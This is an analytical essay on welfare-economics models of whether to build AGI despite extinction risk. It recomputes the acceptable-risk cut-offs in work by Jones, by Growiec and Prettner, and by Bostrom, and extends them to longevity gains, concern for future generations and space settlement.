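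With log utility (γ = 1) and the other baseline settings, the planner builds AGI if ε is below about 0.00087. At that value, humanity's expected lifespan after the takeover is about 52 years by Growiec and Prettner's formula. Log utility therefore makes the planner willing to give up an indefinite future for an average of about half a century of explosive growth.

With γ = 1.5, they conclude that the planner never accepts AGI, because their computer search found no value of ε at which the planner was indifferent. "Almost never" would be more accurate. If ε is zero, there is no risk and the planner strictly prefers AGI. Welfare falls smoothly as ε rises from zero, so the planner must also accept some very small positive value. Solving their equation gives about 0.000004, at which humanity would last an average of 1,100 years after the takeover.

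The April version also includes a case where the hazard rises but levels off. The baseline planner then accepts a risk of at most about 0.009% a year, or one in 11,000. This limit is very cautious but still usable, which shows that the refusal in the log-linear version is partly due to a hazard that grows without limit.

### The value of life in the tables

Jones sets a year of life at six years' consumption. In Growiec and Prettner's formula, where utility is zero at subsistence, the value of life depends on starting consumption instead. They describe this as today's level, and their results reveal the number behind it. With γ = 1, a 3% discount rate and 30% growth, their cut-off is 45.36%. Putting this into the formula for δ* gives

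0.4536 = (0.30 − 0.0175) / (0.30 + 0.03 × log c₀)

The solution is log c₀ = 10.76, so c₀ is about 47,000. Their results for other growth rates, discount rates and values of γ imply the same number.

The figure of 47,000 looks like annual American consumption per person in dollars, since it falls between the $40,000 in Jones's 2023 paper and the $56,000 he used later. If it is in dollars, the model sets subsistence at one dollar a year.

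With their utility formula, the value of a life-year is

v(c) = (c^(γ−1) − 1) / (γ − 1)

or log c when γ = 1. The table applies this to c = 47,000. To get a value of a statistical life (VSL), it multiplies v by $47,000 and by the 40 remaining years of life that Jones assumes.

| γ | Value of a life-year, in years of consumption | Implied VSL | Share of maximum utility already reached |
|---|---|---|---|
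| 1 | 11 | $20 million | No maximum |
| 1.5 | 430 | $800 million | 99.5% |
| 2 | 47,000 | $88 billion | 99.998% |

Jones uses a value of a statistical life (VSL) of about $10 million. With γ = 1, the two papers' VSLs differ by a factor of two, which is within the range of reasonable disagreement. With γ = 1.5, the implied VSL is about 80 times his, and with γ = 2 it is almost 9,000 times his.

The planner is so cautious because people in the baseline already have 99.5% of the maximum utility that consumption can provide, as the last column shows. Unlimited wealth can add only the remaining 0.5%, and ordinary growth would deliver part of that anyway. With Jones's value of life and the same γ, people have only 75% of the maximum, so AGI could add far more.

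### Redoing the baseline

The following figures are calculated from the published formulas and do not appear in either paper. They use Growiec and Prettner's growth rates, discount rate and γ, but set the value of a life-year to six years' consumption, as Jones does.

Measure consumption so that today's level is 1. With γ = 1.5, the utility function is

u(c) = 8 − 2/√c

At c = 1, this gives a flow utility of 6 and a marginal utility of 1, so v is 6, as required. Flow utility has a ceiling of 8.

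If consumption grows at rate g, 1/√c shrinks at rate g/2. Adding up discounted utility over all future years gives

W(g) = 8/0.03 − 2/(0.03 + g/2)

These are the ceiling and shortfall terms from Jones's one-time gamble. The two options are worth:

Without a takeover: W = 266.7 − 2/0.03875 = 266.7 − 51.6 = 215.1

Cornucopia: W = 266.7 − 2/0.18 = 266.7 − 11.1 = 255.6

The risk cut-off is therefore

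δ* = 1 − 215.1/255.6 ≈ 16%

This is more than 50 times the published 0.28%. For γ = 2, the utility function is 7 − 1/c, and the same steps give 212.3 without a takeover and 230.3 with cornucopia. The resulting cut-off is about 8%, compared with a published figure of about 0.001%.

Another option is to keep Growiec and Prettner's formula but choose a subsistence level on which a person might survive. The table's middle column uses about $1,100 a year, or $3 a day, which makes starting consumption 43 times subsistence.

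| γ | Published scale | Subsistence at $1,100 a year | Life-year worth 6 years' consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 68% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 9.5% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 1.3% | 8% |

Setting v = 6 and γ = 1.5 also changes other baseline results. The planner accepts certain extinction 63 years after the takeover instead of 196. If an AI that can't be corrected would cause extinction after 50 years, the acceptable chance of getting one rises from 1.2% to 68%. If the risk grows over time, the acceptable ε rises more than 100-fold, to about 0.0005, which gives humanity an expected lifespan of only about 90 years.

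Jones's own figure for γ = 2 was 4.9%. The remaining gap of three percentage points comes from different growth and discount rates. Raising AI growth from 10% to 30% in his model increases the cut-off to 6.3%. Changing his effective discount rate from 2% to 3%, and ordinary growth from 2% to 1.75%, brings it to 7.8%.

The calculation also works in reverse. With γ = 2, Jones's cut-off for infinite consumption is one-fourteenth. Replacing his life-year value of 6 with 47,000 reduces it to about one in 94,000, close to Growiec and Prettner's result. The two papers use nearly the same model for an immediate gamble but differ in the value they give a life-year, which people's choices can help to measure.

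The new cut-offs still depend on how fast the economy would grow without a takeover. Growiec and Prettner's decision tree includes a future in which AGI speeds up growth while people keep control, but their welfare comparison uses 1.75% growth for every future without a takeover. If AI under human control could raise growth to 4%, the 16% cut-off would fall to 11%, because the planner could get more of the benefit without risking a takeover.

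### Which scale is more believable?

Growiec and Prettner give several reasons for setting utility to zero at subsistence. Death counts as zero, so the planner would prefer death to a life worth less than that. People die below subsistence, so it is a natural zero point. Measuring consumption in multiples of subsistence also keeps the choice of currency from affecting the results. Finally, their mounting hazard would be negative if consumption fell below 1, the subsistence level.

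These are good reasons to use some subsistence level, but they don't support a level of one dollar a year, on which nobody could live. A level of $1,100 or $3,000 would fit them equally well. With γ = 1.5, a level of about $2,900 makes a life-year worth six years' consumption, and the formula then gives the same answers as Jones's.

That equivalence means Jones's formula must also have a zero point, a level of consumption below which it counts life as worse than death. This level is uncomfortably high. With today's consumption at $47,000, it is $2,900 a year if γ = 1.5 and $6,700 if γ = 2. More than a billion people live on less than $2,900, and there is no reason to think they would be better off dead. A subsistence scale avoids this problem, at least for everyone above the chosen level.

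The error in Jones's version matters less for this question, though, because consumption starts at the American average and only rises, so the planner never uses the part of the curve where life has negative value. An inflated value of life, by contrast, affects the whole comparison. Jones's error would be more serious if the planner started from the consumption of the world's poor.

A model can both set subsistence at $1,100 and value a life-year at six years' consumption only if γ is about 1.23, which gives a cut-off of 28%. Most of the estimates of γ that economists favour are higher, so a utility function whose curvature changes with income might be a better solution, but neither paper uses one.

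The value of 6 is also imprecise, since it comes from choices about small risks, but moderate errors in it don't restore the published result. Doubling it to 12 in the baseline lowers the cut-off from 16% to 9%. The cut-off would fall to 1% only if a life-year were worth about 120 years' consumption, which implies a VSL of around $225 million.

### What is left of the paper's conclusions

Growiec and Prettner conclude that, with realistic risk aversion, the planner would reject AGI in nearly all scenarios unless it were almost completely safe. This conclusion does not hold after the change of scale. A cut-off of 0.28% is below almost every expert estimate of p(doom) that they cite, so the planner would reject AGI under almost any of them. A cut-off of 16% falls in the middle of those estimates, so the decision depends on which experts the planner believes.

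The tolerable immediate risk is sensitive to γ, but less so than originally reported. On the published scale, raising γ from 1 to 2 reduces the tolerable risk by a factor of about 40,000, partly because it also raises the value of life from 11 years' consumption to 47,000. With the value of a life-year fixed at 6, the factor is between 7 and 8.

γ also needs careful interpretation because, in this utility function, it governs both dislike of gambles and reluctance to let consumption vary over time. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge this and suggest a more general function that would separate the two. They also suggest that humanity's collective attitude to risk may differ from an average person's, which would make estimates of γ based on individuals a poor guide.

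The case for spending more on safety is much more robust, because the willingness-to-pay calculation uses γ = 1, where its value of a life-year is 11 and the choice of scale matters least.

The scenarios don't depend on the utility scale. An AI can pass every test at takeover and still cause extinction later, and a planner should care about that even with a lower value of life. With v = 6 and γ = 1.5, certain extinction 50 years after takeover is still unacceptable, because it would destroy 23% of the value of cornucopia, while AGI's advantage over ordinary growth is only 16%. Jones's one-time gamble can include such a danger only as an equivalent risk at the start, and calculating that risk requires an estimate of when the failure would come.

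## What changes if AI also lengthens lives?

In Jones's one-time gamble, a planner with γ = 2 accepts up to a 4.9% risk of extinction in return for growth of 10% a year. If the same AI also halves the ordinary death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, the planner accepts up to 29%. With γ = 3, the cut-off rises from 1.9% to 26.5%. Without the medical gain, even infinite consumption would raise the cut-off only from 4.9% to 7.1% for γ = 2, and from 1.9% to 2.6% for γ = 3.

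Consumption can only make each year better, up to a ceiling that is already close for the average American if γ is 2 or 3. Medicine adds more years. Extinction takes years away, so the planner can set one against the other without converting either into consumption. Jones describes the two as being "in the same units". In his running-time model, a person's chance of surviving T years is

S(T) = exp(−(δ + m)T)

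where δ is the yearly risk of extinction and m is the yearly risk of an ordinary death. Only the sum matters to that person. If an AI adds half a percentage point of extinction risk a year and removes half a point of ordinary mortality, everyone is as likely as before to be alive in any future year, and the extra growth costs them nothing. Humanity as a whole is worse off in one respect, since people who die of ordinary causes leave successors.

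In the one-time gamble, mortality enters through the effective discount rate, r = ρ − b + m. Halving m lowers r from 2% to 1.5%. With γ = 2, life at the ceiling for ever is then worth 7/0.015 = 466.7 instead of 350. The shortfall at 10% growth is 1/0.115 = 8.7, which leaves 458, compared with 325 without AI. The cut-off is therefore

δ* = 1 − 325/458 = 29%

The table separates the benefit of faster growth from that of lower mortality. Jones does not report the column for halved mortality alone, but it can be calculated from his formula by keeping growth at 2%.

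| γ | 10% growth only | Halved mortality only | Both | Halved mortality and infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 28% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 26% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 25% | 26.5% | 27% |

In Jones's model, halving mortality would justify taking a 25–28% risk of extinction whatever the value of γ, so the curvature of utility matters much less once AI improves medicine. Jones thinks faster growth and lower mortality would come together, because an AI that could raise growth to 10% would surely also find ways to reduce mortality. But halving the death rate is a large change, which in his model doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

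### Why a lower discount rate reverses the result

A planner who gives the future more weight accepts less risk if AI does not lengthen lives, but far more if it does. Jones shows this for a singularity by lowering ρ − b from 1% to −0.45%, so that the birth rate b exceeds the planner's discount rate ρ. With γ = 2, the cut-off for acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if mortality stays the same, but rises from 30% to 91% if AI halves it. With γ = 3, the new cut-offs are 0.9% and 91%, respectively. Assuming 10% growth instead of a singularity gives very similar results.

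The reversal comes from dividing by a number close to zero. The effective discount rate is now 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it, so life at the ceiling forever is worth 7/0.0055 = 1,273 without AI and 7/0.0005 = 14,000 with it. As the rate with AI approaches zero, the value of the future with AI grows without limit while the value of the future without it stays finite, so the cut-off approaches 100%. The exact cut-off depends on how close the rate is to zero. The formula gives 84% when ρ − b is −0.4% and 52% when it is zero.

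Much of this gain comes from extra people. Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so a lower death rate makes the population grow half a percentage point faster forever. A planner who barely discounts future welfare puts enormous value on the large populations this eventually produces.

Jones anticipates this concern with a second example, in which the number of births is fixed. N people are born each year, each lives for LE years with flow utility u(c), and the planner doesn't discount at all. Welfare in a typical year is

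W = (1 − δ) × N × LE × u(c)

With a constant birth rate, doubling the length of life doubles the number of people alive at any time, so a utilitarian would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction to achieve it. Jones concludes that the constant birth rate is not important, which is right in the sense that the acceptable risk remains huge. But doubling lifespans can justify a risk of at most 50% in this example, so a cut-off of 91% depends on faster population growth.

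### Bostrom's rule for launching now or never

Bostrom reaches even higher numbers without counting any future people. He compares the choice to that of a heart patient, who faces a small but mounting risk of death every day without surgery and a much larger one on the operating table. He argues that refusing AGI isn't safe either, because without it everyone now alive will die within decades.

His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly the gap between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the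 launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97%. The general rule is

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after AGI, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. With Jones's death rates and no change in quality, this gives 50%, the same as his fixed-births example, since both calculations simply compare undiscounted years.

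Bostrom considers 1,400 years conservative because AGI might also prevent accidents and infectious diseases. He tries a far smaller gain of 20 years, from 40 to 60, which lowers the threshold to 33%. The threshold rises to 67% if life after AGI is also twice as good, and to 93% if it is ten times as good. With the full 1,400 years, quality hardly changes the threshold, which is 98.6% if life is twice as good and 99.7% if it is ten times as good.

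These quality weights are not subject to the ceiling on utility that makes Jones's planner cautious. In Jones's model with γ = 2, unlimited consumption makes a year only 7/6 as good as an average American year today. With that ratio and the 20-year gain, the threshold is 43%, well below 67%. Bostrom's weights can include better health and the gains of people much poorer than Americans, so a ratio of 2 is not absurd, but he doesn't give the defence that a ratio of 10 needs.

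### If later years count for less

The 97% threshold treats 1,400 years as exactly 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. To model this, he applies the usual risk-aversion formula to years of life (L) instead of consumption:

u(L) = L^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

He sets γ at 0.26, based on research into how people value the length of their lives, and tests a range of 0.15 to 0.35. This γ is separate from the one for consumption and much lower. At 0.26, doubling a person's remaining years makes their future 1.67 times as good, so they would refuse the coin flip but accept a 40% chance of death.

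Bostrom also tries discounting future years, with 3% as his middle rate. The table shows the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching. He reports the figures for γ = 0 without discounting, and the others come from his formulas.

| Quality of life after AGI | γ for life-years | 1,400 years, no discounting | 1,400 years, 3% discounting | 60 years, no discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
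| Same as now | 0 | 97% | 44% | 33% |
| Same as now | 0.26 | 93% | 35% | 26% |
| Twice as good | 0 | 99% | 72% | 67% |
| Twice as good | 0.26 | 96% | 61% | 56% |

Discounting matters much more than concave utility. At a 3% discount rate, even an endless life is worth only 1/0.03 ≈ 33 years, while an ordinary remaining life is worth 18. Immortality would raise the first threshold in that column from 44% to about 45%, so the exact figure of 1,400 years no longer matters. In Bostrom's fuller models, where the planner can also wait for safer AI, a short delay is usually optimal, and concave utility makes it somewhat longer.

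With γ below 1, the value of extra years has no upper limit. Longer life avoids the limit that applies to consumption partly because neither Jones nor Bostrom's main model sets a comparable limit on years.

One such ceiling comes from the view Bostrom calls the "full cup", that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. Extra years would then be worth almost nothing to the average person, who can expect to reach 73 anyway, and the case for AGI would depend on better quality of life. Bostrom's rule would put the highest acceptable risk at 50% if life became twice as good, or at 14% with Jones's ratio of 7/6.

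Bostrom rejects the idea that people eventually have enough life. He argues that extra years at 80 seem unattractive mainly because of illness, loneliness and lost abilities, which AGI might cure. He cites Tsevat and colleagues (1998), who asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year of life they would give up to spend the rest in excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. This is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but it doesn't show how much risk anyone would accept for a thousandth year of life.

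### Priority for the worse off

Many people have far more or fewer years left than the average of 40. If AI added 20 years to their lives, someone with 10 years left would accept a risk of up to 67%, while someone with 60 years left would accept only up to 25%. Bostrom expects people who are old, sick or poor to prefer an earlier launch because they have less to lose and more to gain, and because the old and sick might die before a safer one.

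A prioritarian gives extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. Bostrom argues that this favours launching sooner, though he doesn't calculate by how much. In a society of just the two people above, counting their years equally gives a threshold of 36%, and counting the older person's years double raises it to 43%. This effect is much smaller than that of the discount rate.

Whether giving priority to the badly off favours waiting depends on who counts as badly off. Bostrom finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left to live on average than people in rich countries, and so less time to wait, though their younger populations narrow the gap. If people who have already lived long count as better off, priority shifts to the young, which favours waiting. He rejects this view with the example of a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30, and a single dose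 of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. It seems implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just for having lived less so far. The full cup also favours the young, who could lose the ordinary lifespan that the old have already had.

### People who don't exist yet

Bostrom's calculation leaves out everyone who might live later, so extinction counts as no worse than 8 billion separate deaths. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even riskier gambles.

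In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause". He argues that it lets Bostrom present reckless conclusions and then say they merely follow from a perspective he was exploring. Häggström holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leaving future generations for later work that may never appear.

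Bostrom also posted the paper on LessWrong, an online forum, where a similar argument followed. He wrote there that he doesn't claim the person-affecting stance is correct. He sees it as one voice in a "moral parliament", in which a person who is unsure about ethics gives weight to several theories. One commenter objected that earlier generations, reasoning the same way, would have gambled everything on tenuous chances of immortality. Bostrom then argued that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. The commenter agreed that governments favour the living, but said this is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

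That distinction still holds even if only existing people count, since many of them want humanity to continue. AI researcher Jan Kulveit made this point in the same discussion, adding that people want their children to have happy lives and want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours waiting but concern for ageing parents favours haste, and in the paper he suggests that the two may roughly cancel out. He thought AI could help people understand the world better. He said that the wish for the world not to end belonged in the separate analysis he had set aside. This leaves the strongest part of Kulveit's objection unanswered, because the wish for humanity to survive has no obvious counterpart that favours haste.

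Bostrom's rule can include that wish. Suppose each person values humanity's survival as much as k extra years of their own life, and humanity is certain to survive without AGI. If L₀ and L₁ are the years of life they expect without AGI and after a successful launch, launching is better when

(1 − x) × (L₁ + k) > L₀ + k

| Value of humanity's survival (k), in years of one's own life | Threshold if AGI gives 1,400 years | Threshold if AGI gives 60 years |
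|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 33% |
| 40 | 94% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 57% | 1.9% |
| 10,000 | 12% | 0.2% |

Someone who cares as much about humanity's survival as about their own remaining 40 years would still accept an enormous risk for 1,400 years of life. If the medical gain is modest, the same concern lowers the highest risk they would accept by more than a third. The acceptable risk therefore depends heavily on k, but there is little evidence for either a large or a small value. One LessWrong commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked a simple, unqualified question did not rate extinction as uniquely bad. Häggström suspects that most people would dismiss the idea of risking an AI apocalypse for a thousand-year life, even if the risk were 1%, but he offers no survey.

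Häggström and Kulveit also object that a surgeon needs the patient's consent. Häggström would require consent from a solid majority of the world's population, and finds it shocking that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Bostrom told Kulveit that calculating the trade-offs can inform a patient's choice without taking it away.

### Will AGI deliver the extra years, and could anything else?

Jones and Bostrom both assume that aligned AGI would achieve the medical gain, and neither estimates the probability that it would. Bostrom's rule can allow for failure, however. If a successful launch has only a 10% chance of giving people 1,400 years and otherwise leaves them with 40, life expectancy after it is 176 years, and the highest acceptable risk of killing everyone falls from 97% to 77%. With a 1% chance, the acceptable risk is 25% if people value every year equally and about 11% under Bostrom's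 concave utility.

Lives might also lengthen without AGI. Jones assumes that mortality without AI stays at 1% a year for ever. If ordinary medicine would halve it 50 years later than AI would, his formula gives a cut-off of 20% instead of 29% for γ = 2 and 10% growth. In Bostrom's model, a 50% chance that people would live for 1,400 years without AGI lowers the threshold from 97% to 49%.

Bostrom accepts that effective anti-aging treatments, whether from weaker AI or from ordinary research, would strengthen the case for waiting to launch AGI. He says that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch AGI 50 years from now. He treats this as a variation on the model and does not estimate how likely it is. Commenters on LessWrong objected that a paper whose argument rests on 170,000 deaths a day should estimate the chances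 of the most obvious other way to prevent them. In reply to a separate comment about preserving bodies at low temperature for later revival, Bostrom said that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make waiting more attractive, but had so far been slow.

### A few very long lives

Bostrom's rule depends only on the average number of years, so it can favour extremely unequal outcomes. In a footnote, he lets x stand for the expected fraction of people who die at launch instead of the chance that everyone dies. A LessWrong commenter pointed out what this implies. Suppose an AI would certainly kill 97% of humanity and give the other 3% another 1,400 years each. The average is 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, which is more than 40, so the rule favours the deal. Most people would find the deal monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about the future should prefer it to a 97% chance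 of total extinction, because the survivors could rebuild.

Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, and was not meant to show what risk is acceptable. He also suggested that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting a technology go ahead, even if the numbers are the same. He added that people who care about equality may object to the lottery because its results are uneven.

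The concave utility in his later models does little to remove the problem. With γ = 0.26, a life of 1,400 years is still worth almost 14 lives of 40 years, so killing 92% of people to give the remaining 8% that lifespan would count as an improvement. Avoiding this conclusion would require assigning much less value to very long lives or adding a rule against sacrificing some people to benefit others.

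## What is settling space worth in these models?

The calculations so far leave out space settlement. It doesn't appear in Jones's equations or in Growiec and Prettner's, and Bostrom's 2026 rule counts only people alive today. Settlement could add value in four ways: more consumption per person, more people, a longer future, and a lower risk that one disaster kills everyone. With bounded utility, the extra consumption adds very little value. A total utilitarian would attribute almost all the value of settlement to the extra people, whereas a person-affecting view gives their existence no value.

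### More for each person

Waste heat eventually limits economic growth on Earth. In the interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman points out that the planet would become uninhabitable if machines gave off more heat than it could radiate. People now use about 10¹³ watts, while sunlight delivers about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts to the top of the atmosphere. Shulman estimates that harvesting 5–10% of that sunlight would be close to the most Earth could sustain. This would provide about a million watts per person, roughly a thousand times present use.

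If energy use rises in step with output, an economy growing at 30% a year reaches that point in 23 years, and one growing at 10% in 69 years. The rest of the solar system offers about 2 billion times as much energy, which the economy growing at 30% would use up in another 71 years.

All that energy adds little welfare under Jones's calibration with γ = 2, where flow utility is 7 − 1/c and today's level is 6. A thousandfold rise in consumption, which Earth might support by itself, brings flow utility to 6.999. Resources beyond Earth could then add at most 0.001, so a planner who was already that rich would risk extinction for them only if the chance were below one in 7,000. With log utility, using the whole solar system's energy would raise the same planner's flow utility from 12.9 to 34.3, and the planner would accept a 62% risk of extinction to get it. None of these models includes goods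 that only space could provide, and such goods might raise the limit on utility.

### More people

For a total utilitarian, twice as many equally happy people are worth twice as much, without limit. Bostrom's 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste* applies this to the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxy groups that contains the Milky Way. He assumes 10¹³ stars with 10 billion people living around each, or 10²³ people in all. If a life lasts about a century, about 10¹⁴ potential lives are lost for every second that settlement is delayed. If computers powered by the stars ran simulated human minds instead, each star could support about 10²⁵ of them, and the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives a second.

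The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, uses a much lower figure of 300 million people per star. Even so, the Milky Way's 200 billion stars would hold 6 × 10¹⁹ people, 10 billion times the 6 billion he assumes for Earth. He also notes that nobody knows whether simulated minds would have experiences that matter morally.

On a person-affecting view, none of these people count, because they will exist only if humanity chooses to settle space. Settlement then matters only for its benefit to people already alive. For someone who lived for the 1,400 years in Bostrom's 2026 paper, that benefit would be the enjoyment of seeing ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light get 140 light years from Earth.

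The huge losses per second seem to call for haste, yet Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion in 2003. Suppose the settled future would last H years and be equally valuable in each. A delay of D years loses a share D/H of the total. Cutting extinction risk by Δ gains a share Δ of the total. The two balance when

D = Δ × H

If H is a billion years and Δ is one percentage point, D is 0.01 × 10⁹, or ten million years. The number of people drops out of the calculation because delay and extinction risk affect the same population. A larger settled population therefore increases the losses from delay and extinction in the same proportion.

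This exchange rate depends on humanity being safe while it waits. If each year of waiting carries a one-in-10,000 chance of extinction from some other cause, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point justifies only about a hundred years of delay, and the lifetime of galaxies hardly affects the decision.

### Now or never, or now or later

Bostrom's rate compares settling soon with settling later. A planner deciding whether to build AGI may face a different choice, in which refusing it means never leaving Earth. Let S be the value of a settled future and E the value of a future on Earth. Suppose AGI leads to settlement if it doesn't kill everyone, and that without it humanity still has a probability q of settling eventually. The risk cut-off is

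δ* = 1 − [qS + (1 − q)E] / S

Because S is much larger than E, this is very close to 1 − q. If q is zero, Tarsney's population figures and equal durations give a cut-off of 99.99999999%, so the planner would build AGI even if the chance of survival were only one in ten billion. If q is 99%, the cut-off is about 1%. If settlement is certain either way and refusing AGI only delays a billion-year settlement by a century, the cut-off is one in ten million.

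Total utilitarians who place the same value on future people can therefore reach opposite conclusions about AGI if they disagree on the factual question of whether refusing it now would permanently prevent space settlement.

"Never" is a strong assumption over such long periods. It requires a ban on AGI that lasts as long as humanity does, or some other disaster or permanent stagnation that comes first. Settlement might also be possible without AGI. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, base their plan for settling the universe on small automated probes, and assume that AI and self-copying machines will become available within a few millennia. But they note that a ship carrying human couples, life support and a factory could do the same job, though it would weigh thousands of tons and bring social problems.

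AGI might not lead to settlement either. If AGI that goes well leads to settlement with probability s, the cut-off becomes roughly 1 − q/s, which is 37.5% when q is 50% and s is 80%. If s is lower than q, perhaps because an aligned AI would keep people comfortable at home, a total utilitarian would refuse AGI even if it were perfectly safe.

The same distinction explains why, when AI doesn't affect mortality, Jones's cut-off (the highest extinction risk worth accepting for infinite consumption) falls to zero as the effective discount rate does. With γ = 2, the cut-off is 7.1% at a discount rate of 2%, 0.7% at 0.1% and 0.07% at 0.01%. Ordinary growth would eventually bring nearly the same welfare. Without discounting, the few centuries of waiting are a negligible part of an endless future, while extinction destroys all of that future.

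In these models, refusing AGI forever gives up at most a seventh of the value of the best possible future if the benefit of AGI is higher consumption, and nearly all of it if the benefit is a larger population. Jones's 91% cut-off for acceptable extinction risk, which assumes halved mortality and little discounting, belongs with the population cases.

### Expansion at a constant speed

Leaving Earth would also let humanity last longer. Tarsney conservatively assumes that Earth will stay habitable for another 500 million years, while the last stars should burn for about 10¹⁴ years. But the extra time has value only if humanity survives to use it. With a constant population and a yearly extinction risk of one in a million, the chance of lasting 500 million years is exp(−500), so being able to outlive Earth adds almost nothing to the expected value of the future. At a yearly risk of one in a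 billion, it multiplies that value by about 2.5, and at one in ten billion by about 20.

The hazard matters even more once the population is spreading. Ships that travel outwards in every direction at a constant speed settle a sphere whose radius grows in proportion to time t, so its volume grows as t³. If welfare is proportional to volume and the yearly hazard is r, expected value is proportional to

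∫₀^∞ t³ × exp(−rt) dt = 6/r⁴

The expected value of a constant population is proportional to 1/r, where r is the extinction hazard, so halving the hazard doubles it. For a population expanding through space, value is proportional to 1/r⁴, and halving the hazard multiplies it by 16 because humanity lasts twice as long on average and its ships get twice as far in each of three dimensions in that time.

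Suppose a successful AGI permanently halved the risk of extinction from everything else. A total utilitarian would accept a 50% chance of immediate extinction for that benefit if the population is constant, and a 94% chance if it is expanding.

A discount rate enters the integral in the same way as a hazard. At a rate of 1% a year, 99% of the value of endless expansion comes in the first thousand years, and no ship could travel more than a thousand light years in that time. Other galaxies therefore don't matter at the discount rates economists normally use, so Jones, and Growiec and Prettner, can safely leave them out. Nearby stars might still matter if settlement began soon.

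Growth as t³ is also much slower in the long run than growth by a fixed percentage, falling to 3% a year after a century and 0.3% after a thousand years. Any positive discount rate or hazard eventually outweighs it, so the total stays finite. harsimony found impossible cut-offs above 100% with fast population growth, but these would not arise here because they require the population to grow exponentially for ever.

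### Tarsney's two futures

Tarsney uses this kind of growth to ask whether a charity should spend $1 million on preventing extinction or on public health in poor countries. He estimates that the health spending would provide 10,000 quality-adjusted life years. To estimate the effect of spending on extinction prevention, he supposes that devoting all of humanity's working time to it for the next thousand years could lower the risk by one percentage point. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that time, so it lowers the risk by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He thinks this estimate is almost certainly too pessimistic.

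In one version of the model, people start settling other stars in a thousand years and spread at a tenth of the speed of light, while in the other they stay on Earth. The hazard r covers both later disasters and anything that would make an earlier extinction matter less. For example, if humans died out, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth, or a civilisation from elsewhere might settle the same stars.

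With space settlement, preventing extinction is worth more than public health if r is below 0.0135% a year, or about 1.3% a century. Without settlement, r must be below 0.0000012% a year, which is 11,000 times stricter. Tarsney considers the first threshold plausible and the second extremely demanding. But the case can hold without settlement under other assumptions. If $1 million lowered the risk of extinction by one in ten billion and Earth produced 100 times as much welfare as today, the threshold without settlement would be 0.6% a year.

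With settlement, the value of preventing extinction is 3.3 times that of public health at a hazard of 0.01% a year, 33,000 times at 0.001% and 47 million times at 0.0001%. The first tenfold cut in the hazard raises the value 10,000-fold, as the formula 6/r⁴ predicts. The second raises it only 1,400-fold, because ships reach the edge of the Milky Way after 1.3 million years and then enter much emptier space. The formula therefore overstates the gain from safety once the hazard is very low.

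Tarsney doesn't apply his model to AGI, but his figures can be used to evaluate the gamble of building it. The table assumes that successful AGI starts settlement immediately, that the hazard is the same in every future, and that settling a century later would bring no additional danger.

| Yearly hazard afterwards (r) | Cut-off if the alternative is never settling | Cut-off if the alternative is settling 100 years later |
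|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96.5% | 9.2% |
| 0.01% | 99.996% | 1.0% |
| 0.001% | 99.999996% | 0.1% |
| 0.0001% | Over 99.9999999% | 0.01% |

The 96.5% figure is too low because Tarsney spreads the galaxy's stars evenly, which puts too few near the Sun. The values in the last column arise because a century's delay multiplies the value of settlement by exp(−100r), the chance of surviving that century. The planner will therefore accept at most about as much risk from AGI now as humanity would face by waiting.

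A safer long-run future pushes the two cut-offs in opposite directions. It makes settlement more valuable, which justifies a bigger gamble if the chance will never come again, but it also makes waiting safer, so there is no reason to gamble when the chance will still be there later.

### High risk makes the prize smaller

Many people who worry about extinction believe that the risk is high and that preventing it is overwhelmingly important because the future could be so large. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that these beliefs are in tension. Humanity can expect only four more centuries' worth of value if the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, but nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%.

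Thorstad calculates the value of an action that cuts this century's risk by a tenth, say from 20% to 18%, and leaves later risks unchanged. He expresses it as a multiple of the value of the present century.

| Risk per century | Constant value per century | Value growing as t² | Value growing as t³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 | 4.5 | 60.5 |
| 2% | 0.1 | 495 | 73,505 |
| 0.2% | 0.1 | 49,950 | 75 million |

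If value stays constant over time, the action is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. Cutting a high risk by a tenth is a bigger reduction than cutting a low risk by a tenth, but it protects a shorter future, and the two effects cancel. If value grows cubically, the action is worth over a million times more at a risk of 0.2% than at 20%. People who think extinction is likely should therefore expect much less value from settling space than people who think it is unlikely.

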